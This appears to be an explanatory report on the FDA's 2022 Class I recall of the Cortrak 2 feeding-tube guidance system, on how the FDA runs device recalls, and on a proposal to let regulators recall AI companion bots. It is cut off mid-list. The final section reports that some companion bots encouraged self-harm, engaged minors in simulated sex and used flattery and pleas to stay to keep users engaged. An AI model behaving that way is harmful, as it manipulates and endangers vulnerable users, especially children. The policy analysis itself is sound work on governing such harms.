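# The FDA's Class I recall of a feeding-tube guidance system as a precedent for recalling deployed AI systems

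## The feeding-tube recall of 2022 and the question it raises for AI

The Cortrak 2 Enteral Access System is a bedside device that helps hospital staff guide a feeding tube through a patient's nose into the stomach or small bowel. In March 2022 its maker, the American company Avanos Medical, wrote to hospitals about 60 injuries and 23 deaths since 2015 in which a tube had gone to the wrong place while staff were using the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then listed the company's action as a Class I recall, the most serious kind. The FDA defines a recall as a firm's correction or removal of a marketed product that breaks the law the agency enforces. Avanos chose correction, so hospitals did not have to return anything. It sent a letter, rewrote the labelling and committed to retiring one software feature.

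Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give regulators a similar power over AI systems that people already use. These systems usually involve no physical product to return, so a recall carried out through letters, labels and software is a closer comparison than, for example, a recall of contaminated food. How close it is depends on what the device did, what went wrong and what the maker changed.

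### How the device works, and how a tube does harm

A nurse who places a feeding tube "blind", with no camera or X-ray to follow it, cannot see whether it has entered the gullet or the windpipe. Between September 2005 and March 2011, the UK's National Patient Safety Agency recorded 21 deaths and 79 cases of harm from tubes that ended up in the lower airways. These figures appear in *CORTRAK 2 Enteral Access System for placing nasoenteral feeding tubes* (2016), a briefing by NICE, the institute that advises England's health service on treatments and equipment. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority counted 44 misplaced narrow feeding tubes between January 2011 and October 2013, 24 of them serious events. In one case, according to the report, staff followed the correct procedure, but a chest X-ray showed that the tube had entered a bronchus, one of the branches of the windpipe.

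A feeding tube that enters the airway can injure the patient in two ways. The tip can pierce the lung on the way in, letting air escape into the chest and collapse the lung (a pneumothorax). Or the tube can come to rest in the airway unnoticed, and staff then pump liquid feed through it. *Avanos Medical Recalls Cortrak 2 Enteral Access System*, the FDA's public notice of the recall, lists reported injuries that fit both patterns, including respiratory failure, collapsed lungs, pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, and holes in the wall of the lung, esophagus or bowel.

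The Cortrak 2 lets the operator track a feeding tube on a monitor during insertion. NICE's *Technology overview* describes three parts. Inside each tube is a stylet, a thin steel wire with a small electromagnetic coil at its tip, which transmits a signal. A receiver placed on the patient over the lower end of the breastbone picks up the signal. A cable carries it to the monitor, which shows the tip's path from the front, from the side and in cross-section as the tube advances. When the tip seems to have reached the right position, the operator pulls out the stylet and leaves the tube in place.

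The drawing shows where the tip is relative to the receiver and is not an image of the tube inside the body. If the receiver slips or sits crooked, the line on the screen shifts even though the tube hasn't moved. The operator also has to interpret the line. A path that veers away from the midline high in the chest may mean the tube is heading into a lung, and the screen doesn't help an operator who misses that sign.

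The 2022 recall covered this guidance system, not the tubes. The firm had begun a separate, less serious Class II recall of the tubes in December 2017, which the agency closed in November 2021 (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall CORTRAK 2 Nasogastric/Nasointestinal (NG/NI) Feeding Tubes*, 2018).

### From the first warning to the end of the recall

The FDA first warned hospitals about the Cortrak 2 in January 2018, four years before the recall, when the device still carried the Corpak MedSystems name. From January 2012 to July 2017, the agency had received 51 reports of collapsed lungs in connection with the device, 11 of which mentioned a death. Most of the patients needed urgent treatment, such as a needle or tube through the chest wall to let the air out. In the final version of the letter, *CORRECTION* (2018), the FDA wrote that it could not definitively connect the collapsed lung to the death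 in every case. It also could not tell whether the device did better or worse than blind insertion, which collapses a lung in fewer than one case in 200, because it had only the reports that people chose or were required to submit.

The letter needed a correction because the first version, dated 11 January, gave wrong figures for a rival system, the Kangaroo, which uses a camera in the tube's tip. *FDA Warns Doctors of Collapsed Lungs and Deaths* (Brennan, 2018) reported that the FDA had cleared three such guidance systems for sale, each with its own way of tracking the tube. The corrected count for the Kangaroo was one nonfatal collapsed lung, and the operator in that case had placed the tube blind, without switching to the video console. The report named the device even though its guidance function had played no part.

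Much of the advice in the FDA's 2018 letter is similar to what Avanos told hospitals in 2022. The FDA recommended that staff confirm the tube's final position by their institution's protocol, especially if the insertion had been difficult or the patient was on a breathing tube or not fully conscious. It also told them to watch the whole trace as it formed and not to rely only on where the tip ended up.

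In June 2019 the FDA cleared an updated Cortrak 2 with a new computer board, a new operating system and restyled buttons, after an outside firm had reviewed the application. The file, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics republishes, compares the old and new statements of the device's purpose and marks them as the same apart from the branding. The label still included confirming that a tube was in the right place.

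Avanos applied to change that wording at the end of February 2022. It emailed its customers on 18 and 21 March, as MedTech Dive reported, and the FDA cleared the new label on 22 April. In its letter, Avanos called the action a "voluntary field correction" rather than a recall. It told Fox News that the FDA had not requested a recall and that the company had "no expectation that it will do so". Theo Thompson, a lawyer, told Fox News that he thought the term "field correction" looked slightly better for a company because it signals that nobody has yet found a serious health risk. On 13 May the FDA published the action in its database as a Class I recall.

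The FDA opens a database record when a firm starts a correction or removal, and updates it if the agency finds a violation and classifies the action as a recall. Classifying Avanos's action as a recall did not require the company to collect any machines, and a spokesperson said none would leave the market. Fierce Biotech's *Avanos Medical faces Class I recall for feeding tube system* said this was not a recall in the literal sense, though it was an ordinary recall by the FDA's definition.

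The recall covered only 629 machines in the United States and 721 worldwide, in sixteen countries. It applied to every serial number, so there was no unaffected batch. RegDataLab's *Z-1032-2022 Class I Terminated* and AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1032-2022*, both copies of the FDA's record, give 9 September 2024 as the date the agency terminated the recall, meaning that it judged all reasonable efforts at correction complete. The remedy consisted of paper materials and one software update, and the process took about two and a half years from first email to closure.

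The death counts of 2018 and 2022 probably include some of the same patients, so adding them would not give a total. The first covers collapsed lungs from 2012 to mid-2017, and the second covers every kind of injury from a misplaced tube since 2015. Neither comes with the number of tubes that staff placed successfully, so a death rate can't be calculated from either.

### The notice, line by line

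Avanos Medical's *Urgent* (2022), the two-page letter to American customers, opens with the 60 injuries and 23 deaths and then lists what each hospital should do.

The letter's first instructions are clerical. Staff were to check every place where a Cortrak 2 might be stored or in use, attach the letter to the operator's manual until a revised manual arrived, and return a form within five business days. The Malaysian version of the letter, also titled Avanos Medical's *Urgent* (2022), includes the form. The signatory acknowledges having received and understood the letter, and ticks a box to say either that the hospital has the device and will attach the letter to the manual, or that it has none. Signed forms would show Avanos that its letter had arrived, but not that staff were placing tubes differently.

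Next, hospitals were to stop using Anonymous Account Mode at once. The Cortrak 2 had two ways of working. In accounts mode each operator logged in with a name and password, and the monitor could save a video of the placement to a USB drive. In anonymous mode nobody logged in, and the machine held the video in memory for immediate review without recording it. One of the specialists whom NICE consulted for its 2016 briefing had already worried that this left no audit trail. Avanos said it would retire the mode later in 2022 through a software update. The American letter gives no reason, but the European one, Avanos Medical's *Urgent* (2022), does: the company wanted appropriate records of tube placements in the system's archive. (The same letter places one of the incidents in the UK and all the others in the United States.)

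The recall's only software change was to remove the mode, so that after the next injury there would be a named operator and possibly a recording to examine. Removing it did not change the signal, the screen or the tube, so a nurse who logs in sees the same trace as one who does not.

The central instruction in the March letter was to confirm placement "per institution protocol". In British practice, that means drawing fluid up the tube and testing it with pH paper, then taking an X-ray if there is doubt. A reading of 5.5 or below indicates that the tube is in the stomach. Avanos left the choice of test to each hospital, which is understandable for a company selling in sixteen countries, but it meant that the protection the instruction gave depended on the local protocol. A hospital whose protocol already accepted the Cortrak trace as confirmation could have followed the letter exactly without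 changing its practice.

A check of this kind can stop staff from pumping feed into a lung, but it comes too late to stop the tube from piercing one. To reduce the risk of piercing, Avanos told users to take extreme care with patients who struggle or move, because the receiver may shift. If the trace left the midline or the tube met resistance, they were to stop, take out the tube and stylet, and examine the patient. At the end of the letter, Avanos restricted the device to trained users and asked hospitals to pass the warning on to anyone they had transferred a machine to.

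### What the old label claimed

The recall stems from a claim in the FDA's January 2012 clearance of the Cortrak 2, available as Innolitics' *CORTRAK ENTERAL ACCESS DEVICE*. In it, Corpak described the device as an aid to placing tubes and added that it "can be used to confirm placement of feeding tubes" before feeding begins. Corpak supplied no clinical data, and the FDA cleared the device because it was similar to one already on the market.

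The April 2022 wording replaces that sentence with a phrase saying that the system assists clinicians "in conjunction with institution protocols". In the summary it filed, a copy of which is at Innolitics, Avanos compares the two versions and states that only the labelling changed, with design, materials and performance unchanged. Avanos also says that it updated its risk file to eliminate the risks of using the device for confirmation, and that the difference in labelling had no impact on safety or effectiveness. That last statement is standard in an application to show that a new version is equivalent to an old one, but it reads oddly next to a letter about 23 deaths.

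The old position was less clear than the 2012 sentence suggests. NICE found in 2016 that the manufacturer offered the device as a substitute for X-ray confirmation, although its instructions told users to ultimately confirm the tube's position by their facility's protocol. NHS England had already told British hospitals in 2013 that a pH test or X-ray was vital even with a placement device, after two patients died with feed in their airways. Staff who relied on the headline claim might therefore have skipped a check that a careful reader of the manual would have made. According to the Canadian government's notice, which Fox News quoted, the injuries and deaths occurred while staff were operating the device in line with its labelled instructions and intended use. The instructions were inconsistent enough for that description to cover a wide range of behaviour, but it still makes it hard to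 blame the harm on users who ignored the manual.

The claim was also a selling point. NICE calculated that using the Cortrak 2 adds about £70 to £76 to the cost of each placement if staff still have to run a pH test or an X-ray. One specialist commenting on NICE's briefing thought the savings could be worthwhile if the device reliably replaced the X-ray. Another doubted that a hospital would save much, because other services would probably use the freed X-ray slots. Avanos's website was still advertising a reduced need for X-rays in 2022. A manufacturer has good commercial reasons to keep such a claim for as long as it can, which may partly explain why it remained in use for four years after the 2018 warning.

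By then, others had repeated the claim. The American Society for Parenteral and Enteral Nutrition (ASPEN), a professional body, had published a table that listed FDA approval for verifying the tube tip's position as one of the Cortrak's advantages. ASPEN's *Nasoenteric Feeding Tube Placement and Verification* told readers to replace that line with the new instruction. Avanos could rewrite its own manual, but it depended on others to correct the claim in guidelines, training slides and hospital protocols. The FDA cleared the system again in June 2024, three months before it closed the recall. Innolitics' *CORTRAK 2 Enteral Access System (20-0950)* contains the 2022 wording unchanged.

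### What there is to recall in an AI system

An AI chatbot or coding assistant also has several parts, some of which are much easier for its developer to change than others. The central part is the model, a neural network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted over a huge quantity of examples. The weights are stored as a file that is as simple to copy as any other large file.

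People rarely use a model by itself. The company that offers it adds standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's text and which might set its tone or put certain subjects off limits. Filters, often smaller models, screen requests and answers and block some of them. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email. An app or website carries text between the user and the model. The AI system is the model and all these parts together, and two companies' products can behave quite differently even when built on identical weights.

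Who can change a model depends on where its weights are stored. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can alter it for everyone in an afternoon, and users may not notice. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the old copies keep working, and the developer may not know who has them.

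An update can change any of these parts. The developer may train the model further, which produces new weights, or keep the weights and rewrite the instructions, tighten a filter or remove a tool. Removing a tool resembles Avanos's removal of Anonymous Account Mode, because users lose one function and the rest of the product stays the same. Further training is less contained, because the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so an adjustment meant for one kind of answer can affect others.

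A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. For a hosted model this can be quick if the developer has kept the old weights and the instructions and filters used with them. A rollback also brings back the old version's faults, and it does not undo what the newer version has already done, such as sending an email or writing code that is now running elsewhere. The Cortrak recall did not include a rollback. There was no safer earlier version to return to, since the 2012 label had carried the same claim.

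Avanos knew which hospitals had its 721 machines and could write to each of them. It had to delete one sentence from a label and remove one mode from the software, and every machine had a trained operator who could run a second test before feeding began. The FDA had injury reports that named the device, a law the product could violate, and a record it could close when the work was done. Which parts of this process would work for an AI system that millions of people use for purposes its developer never listed, or whose weights are on computers the developer cannot reach?

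## How the FDA recalls a medical device

Companies start almost every device recall themselves. The FDA collects reports of harm, rates the hazard, comments on the company's plan and decides when the company has done enough. It can also order a recall, but it hasn't done so for decades. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, counts 3,934 device recalls from October 2019 to September 2024, none of which the FDA ordered.

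### Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions

More than a third of the high-risk treatment devices approved over the last decade have had a serious recall, according to a study in the medical journal JAMA. The recalled devices had no consistent features that might have identified them beforehand, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA therefore depends heavily on what it learns once a device is in use.

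Part 803 of the federal regulations on food and drugs requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report harm that may involve a device. A manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The deadline is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports of that kind of event.

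The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the duties of the other two groups. Importers also have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and malfunctions to the manufacturer only. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to both, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who the manufacturer is. They may report malfunctions but don't have to. Each January they also send the FDA a summary of the past year's deaths and serious injuries. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals, but doctors' offices are exempt.

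Congress defined a serious injury in the section that follows the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*. The injury must be life-threatening, cause permanent impairment or damage, or require medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. A collapsed lung that needs a chest tube would normally qualify.

The federal regulation *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (eCFR) also requires the manufacturer to investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The FDA treats facts the manufacturer could have learned by phoning the hospital or testing the device as "reasonably known" to it, so it can't claim ignorance of them. If the manufacturer learns more after filing, it must send a supplement.

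FDA officials told GAO that the agency receives and reviews between two and four million adverse event reports a year. It publishes redacted versions in a public database, MAUDE. This system is passive, meaning that the agency relies on others to submit reports, and the FDA has acknowledged that some reports are late or incomplete and some events are never reported. Even a complete report may not show whether the device caused the harm.

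FDA inspections catch some of the problems that companies don't report. In 2023 an FDA investigator visited the maker of a warming blanket for hypothermia patients and found that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The company hadn't reported the burns and had no proper procedure for deciding what to report. The FDA sent it a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

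A much larger failure involved Philips Respironics breathing machines, which contained foam that could break down and release toxic material into the lungs. The news organisation ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that Philips had received thousands of complaints but did not notify the FDA before recalling the machines in 2021. The FDA had also received hundreds of complaints, going back many years. It has since received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the devices. Philips says the foam caused "no appreciable harm", and the FDA says it acted as soon as it learned of safety concerns. The case led two senators to request the GAO audit.

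### When a correction or removal counts as a recall

Under part 806 of the FDA's regulations, a company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk, must report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting. The report covers what went wrong, any injuries, the number of devices, and the name and address of every customer who received one. It also includes a copy of everything the company has sent those customers. Under eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, filing the report doesn't count as an admission that the device caused harm, and the company may deny that it did.

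The duty to report applies even if the user made the mistake, according to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. A company in Avanos's position therefore couldn't have avoided reporting a correction by arguing that nurses had misread the screen.

The FDA then decides whether the action is a recall. To be a recall, it must address a violation serious enough for the agency to take legal action, such as seizing the product. If the violation is minor, or there is none, the action is a market withdrawal. The FDA's *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of a firm that pulls examination gloves from sale because the label has the wrong address.

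A stock recovery concerns products that the firm hasn't marketed or that haven't left its direct control. In the FDA's example, a firm tests its devices for delivering heart stents and finds that the balloons don't fully expand. The fault affects five lots, all still in the firm's factory or warehouse, so holding them back is a stock recovery. If units with the same fault had already gone out to customers, the firm would have to recall those. Routine servicing, such as replacing a worn battery during scheduled maintenance, isn't a recall, nor is enhancing a device that already complies with the law.

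This scheme also covers software fixes. If a programming error makes an infusion pump give patients too little fluid, and the maker sends staff to hospitals to install new software, the FDA would generally treat that as a correction and therefore a recall. In November 2026, React Health announced a "voluntary medical device correction (recall)" of some of its breathing machines. FDA's *Medical Device Correction Update Luna® G3 BPAP System (Model LG3800-30VT)* (2026) explains that a data-handling fault could produce incorrect statistics about the pressure of a patient's therapy. React Health used both "correction" and "recall", whereas Avanos had used only "field correction".

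Companies identified the problem themselves in 3,788 of the recalls GAO counted, or 96 percent. In another 145, the FDA found a violation and told the company, which then acted. The FDA formally requested only one recall in the five years. It had found a manufacturer selling diagnostic devices that the FDA had never approved, and in November 2022 it sent a warning letter asking the company to take them off the market. It formally requested the recall in August 2023, and the company started it that month. The FDA classes all of these recalls as voluntary, including the one it requested.

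The 96 percent figure reflects only who identified the problem, not how long the company had known about it or whether outside pressure prompted it to act. Avanos's recall presumably counts as company-identified, although the FDA had warned hospitals about collapsed lungs four years earlier.

### Rating the hazard

The FDA bases a recall's class on a health hazard evaluation. Its staff consider whether anyone has been hurt and whether existing conditions could expose people to the hazard. They also consider which groups face the greatest risk, how serious and how likely the harm would be, and what its immediate and long-term consequences would be. They don't have to wait for injuries before classifying a recall. If a device has basically the same defect as one the agency has classified before, they can rely on the earlier evaluation.

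The result is one of three classes:

- Class I: there is a "reasonable probability" that using the product, or being exposed to it, will cause "serious adverse health consequences or death".
- Class II: use or exposure may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: use or exposure is "not likely to cause adverse health consequences".

GAO's example of a Class I recall is a blood pump whose catheters pierced the wall of the heart. Its Class II example is a set of replacement joints packed in faulty bags that let the parts oxidise, which could make them wear out early and lead to further surgery. Its Class III example is a breathing circuit whose label gave the manufacturing date as the expiry date, so hospitals would have thrown it away too soon.

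Class II accounted for 3,468 recalls, or 88 percent of the total. Another 350, about 9 percent, were in Class I, and 116 were in Class III. Anaesthesia equipment (which includes ventilators), heart devices and general hospital equipment such as infusion pumps together accounted for three quarters of the Class I recalls.

A recall's class also affects what the company must report. A company must file a part 806 report when there is a "risk to health," a standard that matches the tests for Classes I and II, so it need not report a Class III action. It must still keep a record of the action, including its reasons for not reporting it, until two years after the end of the device's expected life, and show the record to the FDA on request.

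The FDA took an average of 45 business days to classify Class I recalls that began in 2020, and 32 for those that began in 2024. About 40 business days passed between Avanos's first email to customers and the FDA's posting of the recall as Class I. A company can start its correction before the FDA classifies the recall, but until recently the public might hear nothing from the FDA in the meantime.

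Two trade associations and a doctors' organisation told GAO that the FDA doesn't share the factors behind a recall's classification with manufacturers, and they called the process a vacuum. FDA officials replied that they don't supply specific documents but are willing to explain a decision to a manufacturer that asks.

### The company's plan and the FDA's limited say in it

The company writes a recall strategy that sets the recall's depth, meaning how far down the distribution chain it goes (to wholesalers, to retailers or all the way to users). The strategy also covers whether the public needs a warning, either through the general news media or through channels that doctors and hospitals follow, and how many customers the company will contact to check that they received its notice and acted on it.

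These effectiveness checks have five levels. The company contacts every customer at Level A, more than 10 percent but not all at Level B, 10 percent at Level C, 2 percent at Level D and none at Level E. The regulations don't require checks in a voluntary recall, but the FDA recommends that companies consider them in every recall.

The FDA reviews the strategy and may recommend changes, but it can't force a company to accept them when the company started the recall. Officials described several disagreements to GAO. In one, the agency wanted a press announcement and the manufacturer didn't. In others, the agency wanted patients to be told directly, while the manufacturer thought telling their doctors was enough. In another, a manufacturer proposed changing a device's instructions, but the FDA thought the device should be removed. The manufacturer agreed to the FDA's position after emails and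 several teleconferences.

The limit may matter less than it first appears. Newberger, Mullen and Walsh (2025), lawyers who advise device companies, write in *Recalls* that in their experience most manufacturers find a solution the FDA can accept. They add that the agency can influence what customers hear by publishing its own press release. A press release can warn hospitals about a device, but it can't remove the device or rewrite its manual, and some of the people GAO interviewed said that conflicting messages from the company and the agency cause confusion.

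The strategy can also be too weak. In 2022 the FDA warned health care providers about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, and two days later the manufacturer sent customers advice on what to do when this happened. The FDA put the recall in Class I that September. In July 2024 the company changed the recall from a correction to a removal, issuing another notice that told customers to remove the tubes and stop using them. By then it had received 77 complaints, some involving brain injury or death.

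### Notices, progress reports and checks

The company has to notify its customers promptly. The FDA says it may use telegrams or first-class post and should mark Class I and Class II letters "urgent", preferably in bold red type. The letter should identify the product, briefly explain the hazard, tell the customer what to do and include an easy means of reply, such as a prepaid postcard. It should not contain promotional material. Companies still fax some notices, according to Rita Redberg, a cardiologist who told ProPublica that the notification system was "primitive by today's standards".

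The FDA also generally expects a company to tell customers in its recall letter to stop using or distributing any remaining product. Avanos gave that instruction for only one mode.

During the recall, the FDA asks the company for status reports, generally every two to four weeks. The reports list how many customers the company has notified, how many have responded, how many devices it has corrected or taken back, and the results of any effectiveness checks. The FDA or a contractor may also run audit checks, phoning or visiting customers to see whether they received the notice and followed it.

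If the recall isn't working, the FDA can send an "ineffective recall" letter. It can then warn the public, request or order a recall, or ask the Justice Department to seek an injunction, which is a court order to stop the violation.

FDA officials told GAO that they often don't read the status reports or visit customers. For many recalls, the main evidence that customers have acted may therefore be a company report that nobody at the agency has read. The officials said they don't have enough staff and give priority to Class I recalls and to the early stages of a recall. In fiscal 2024 they had 1,017 device recalls to process, compared with 318 for drugs and 333 for biological products such as vaccines and blood. Their databases also require a lot of manual data entry.

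### Completion and termination

A recall is complete when the company has corrected every product or retrieved all those it could reasonably expect to recover. The FDA's recall coordinators record it as complete based on what the company tells them. The FDA itself decides when to terminate the recall, and for Class I recalls both its device centre and its inspection office must agree.

GAO measured how long this takes. The last two columns show the average number of business days, counting only recalls that the FDA had terminated by the time of the audit.

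| Recall class | Recalls started | Terminated | From start to termination | From completion to termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | 350 | 98 | 632 | 263 |
| Class II | 3,468 | 1,252 | 479 | 269 |
| Class III | 116 | 58 | 396 | 248 |

A Class I recall lasted 632 business days on average, or about two and a half years. The shortest took 162 days and the longest 1,210. The Cortrak recall was typical, at roughly 620 business days. The true average is probably higher, because 252 of the 350 Class I recalls were still open and the slowest recalls are the most likely to be missing from the calculation.

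FDA policy is to terminate a recall within three months of completion. The agency missed this target in 74 percent of the terminations GAO examined. GAO counted the three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months, so counting three calendar months would show more late terminations. An earlier GAO audit, of recalls from 2005 to 2009, found that 51 percent were late. Officials said termination was on the "back burner".

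A company may have fixed every unit of a device long before the FDA terminates the recall. Trade associations complained to GAO that leaving a recall open after the device is safe again discourages patients from using it. Newberger and colleagues add that an open recall can alarm a potential buyer of the manufacturer. The delay also makes it harder to find out whether recalls work, because an open record could mean that the correction is unfinished or only that the paperwork is.

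### How the FDA can order a recall

In 1990, Congress gave the FDA the power to order device recalls through section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The procedure has two stages, and the FDA can order a recall only in the second.

The FDA must give the company a chance to consult and then find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious, adverse health consequences or death. This test is close to the one for a Class I recall. *Medical Device Recall Authority* (part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations) defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. The rule does not specify how many patients or uses the FDA should consider when judging this probability, so a device that harms one patient in a thousand could meet the test or not, depending on the number chosen.

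After making this finding, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing the device immediately, notify health professionals and hospitals, and instruct them to stop using it. Congress wrote that the health secretary, for whom the FDA acts, "shall" issue this order, but the FDA's regulation uses "may". The order takes effect before any hearing, so hospitals should have stopped using the device by the time the company argues its case.

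The company can then request a hearing, which the FDA ordinarily holds within ten working days of the order, or object in writing. Within 15 working days of the hearing, the FDA gives its decision on whether to confirm the order, change it, withdraw it or add a recall. If the company doesn't respond to the order, the FDA adds the recall within 15 working days of issuing the order.

In a mandatory recall, the FDA has control that it lacks in a voluntary one. The company still drafts the recall strategy, but the FDA can change it, normally within seven working days, and the company must follow the final version. Effectiveness checks are also compulsory. The FDA still can't order a recall of devices from individual patients, although it must make sure that they are told about the risk. It also can't order a device removed from hospitals if removal would endanger patients more than leaving it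 in place, unless an equivalent replacement is immediately available.

On this timetable, the FDA could issue a contested recall order 25 working days after the first order, which is less time than it took on average to classify a Class I recall in 2024. But officials told GAO that the procedure takes a lot of time and resources, and gave this as a reason for not using it to settle disputes over strategy. Presumably most of the time goes into gathering enough evidence to make the initial finding and defend it.

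The same section of the U.S. Code gives the FDA two older powers, dating from 1976. The FDA can order a company to notify users of an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. If notification wouldn't be enough, it can order the company to submit a plan to repair the device, replace it or refund the price. The FDA can order such a plan only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the company designed or made the device badly by the standards of the time, and that the risk didn't come from someone else's carelessness in installing, maintaining or using it. The recall power has no such conditions, so a company can't defeat a recall order merely by showing that users were careless.

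The FDA has ordered four device recalls, the last in 1992. They covered a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. The agency didn't issue the final version of part 810 until November 1996, according to the list of rules on its recall page, so by the time of the audit it had never used the detailed procedure in that rule.

GAO notes that manufacturers almost always start a recall before the FDA has to order one, as we would expect if the threat of an order were credible. The Philips case suggests that the agency can also fail to use its power while complaints accumulate. The count of four orders is consistent with both explanations because it excludes recalls that companies started to avoid an order and recalls that should have happened but didn't.

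### Early alerts and changes since the audit

The FDA has made the most progress in telling the public sooner. In November 2024 its device centre began a trial of "early alerts" for corrections and removals that looked likely to be high-risk recalls. The trial covered five medical areas, including heart devices and general hospital equipment. On 29 September 2025 the centre extended the alerts to all devices. According to the FDA's *What is an Early Alert?*, an alert can appear before the agency has decided whether the company's action is legally a recall.

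In *How Early is Too Early?*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Walsh (2025) report that FDA notices used to appear two to three months after a company wrote to its customers, but that recent alerts appeared after one to three weeks. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA published an alert in December 2024, 14 days after Medline wrote to customers about a problem with its fluid delivery sets. Earlier that year, the FDA's notice had come nearly four months after another Medline letter.

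Gonzalez and Walsh think the FDA probably relies on companies to volunteer information before they file their formal reports. If so, the alerts will be slower when a company is reluctant to talk. The alerts also don't speed up the correction or the FDA's checks on it.

Staffing has been less stable. The FDA had begun hiring three more people for recall work and had signed a contract for a fourth, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 halted the hiring, and the contract was cancelled. Further cuts and departures followed that year. GAO's figures end in September 2024, before the freeze, and Newberger and colleagues assume that the shortage has since got worse. In a sign of recovery, the FDA's senior device officials said at a 2026 industry conference in Boston that they were focusing on rebuilding their staff, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

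GAO made two recommendations to the health department, which oversees the FDA. The department agreed to work out how many staff device recalls need, and said it would consider whether to seek authority over the strategy for recalls that companies initiate. GAO lists both as open. In December 2025 Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Jan Schakowsky introduced a bill that would, among other things, require a standard electronic format for recall alerts so that companies, hospitals and doctors could share them more easily. Later that month the House and Senate versions were still in committee.

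## The case for a power to recall AI systems

The FDA last ordered a device recall in 1992, yet companies carry out hundreds of recalls every year. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, thinks a recall power should work this way and that some AI products should be subject to one. Her policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), argues for a power to recall companion bots, which are chatbots designed to simulate a human relationship. They talk in a human voice, remember earlier conversations and express needs of their own. Some run on dedicated services such as Replika and Character AI, but ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI also have companion features. In a survey she cites, a third of teenagers had used AI bots for friendship, emotional support or intimacy.

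### From intended use to effect on health

Bernstein argues that companion bots lack guardrails, and that some have encouraged users to harm themselves or engaged minors in simulated sex as a result. She also objects that companies design the bots to hold users' attention, with constant flattery and sometimes a plea to stay when the user tries to leave. She adds that children who confide in a bot that always agrees may miss the quarrels and embarrassments that teach them to get on with people. Most of the laws and bills she reviews deal only with the missing guardrails, for example by requiring companies to flag conversations about suicide and point users to help.

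US law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Makers of AI companions generally sell them for companionship rather than treatment, so device law doesn't cover these products. Bernstein proposes that regulators consider a product's effects on people's health, whatever its maker intended. She points out that regulators have widened their scope before. They used to supervise only software built into equipment such as X-ray machines, but in 2013 they began to treat standalone software as a possible medical device.

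Bernstein writes that her approach "does not require expanding FDA authority", only a broader view of which software matters for health. That view is harder to adopt than she suggests, because the intended-use test is in the statute and a regulator can't reinterpret it away entirely. But Darrell West, a Brookings colleague who spoke with her at the Brookings webinar *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), thought the FDA could treat companions as devices "if it were so inclined". Supporters could avoid the dispute by asking Congress for a new law. Congress would then have to decide how large an effect on health brings a product within the law, since Bernstein's evidence also covers social media and video games.

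### Reporting harm and creating the power

In the long term, Bernstein wants AI companions to need approval before launch, as new drugs do. Because so many are already in use, she treats recall as more urgent, and says it can't work unless companies are required to report harm. Reports would cover adverse effects and perhaps changes in use, such as how many hours people spend with a bot. She asks whether schools that give pupils an AI tutor should report as well, because they may see effects that the developer can't. She responds to the objection that this is too much paperwork by saying that companies already collect such data for advertising and training.

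Company records would matter more for AI systems than they did for the feeding tubes, which show up on an X-ray. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said at the Brookings webinar that people use chatbots alone, so nobody else knows what happens in the conversations.

One of Bernstein's reasons for monitoring AI companions throughout their life is wrong about most current products. She writes that AI systems "modify themselves by learning from the data they are fed". Most hosted models don't learn continuously from use. Their weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them, although a companion's stored memory of a user can change how it treats that user. Her other reason is that commercial pressure can lead a company to change a product after launch, and she gives the example of OpenAI altering how ChatGPT responds to users who raise suicidal thoughts. Monitoring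 for this reason is easier to justify and probably easier to do, since a regulator could ask for a report each time the developer makes a significant change.

The recall power is meant to change what companies do even before a regulator uses it. Bernstein argues that a company that makes its bot less flattering or less human loses users to competitors that don't. If a regulator could take any unsafe bot off the market, every company would have to meet the same minimum standard. Companies would also test more carefully and correct faults early to avoid the publicity and lost business of a recall. Bernstein leaves open whether the power should go to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices unfair and deceptive business practices) or a new agency.

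A recall can change or disable a harmful feature and leave the rest of the product in use. Carmakers already repair some recalled vehicles by sending them new software, and an AI developer could fix its system the same way, without the user doing anything. A removal can also be temporary. Bernstein compares it with the FDA's review of new drugs, in which more than a third of applications get a letter listing deficiencies and most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. But by one count in her notes, of 21 new drugs that received such letters in 2023, the FDA had approved only 11 by the end of 2024.

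She also answers some practical objections:

- **Foreign companies.** The government could require Apple and Google to remove a banned companion from their American app stores, and could press payment companies to refuse its business, as it has with online gambling. App stores don't control what people open in a web browser, so this would reduce access without ending it.
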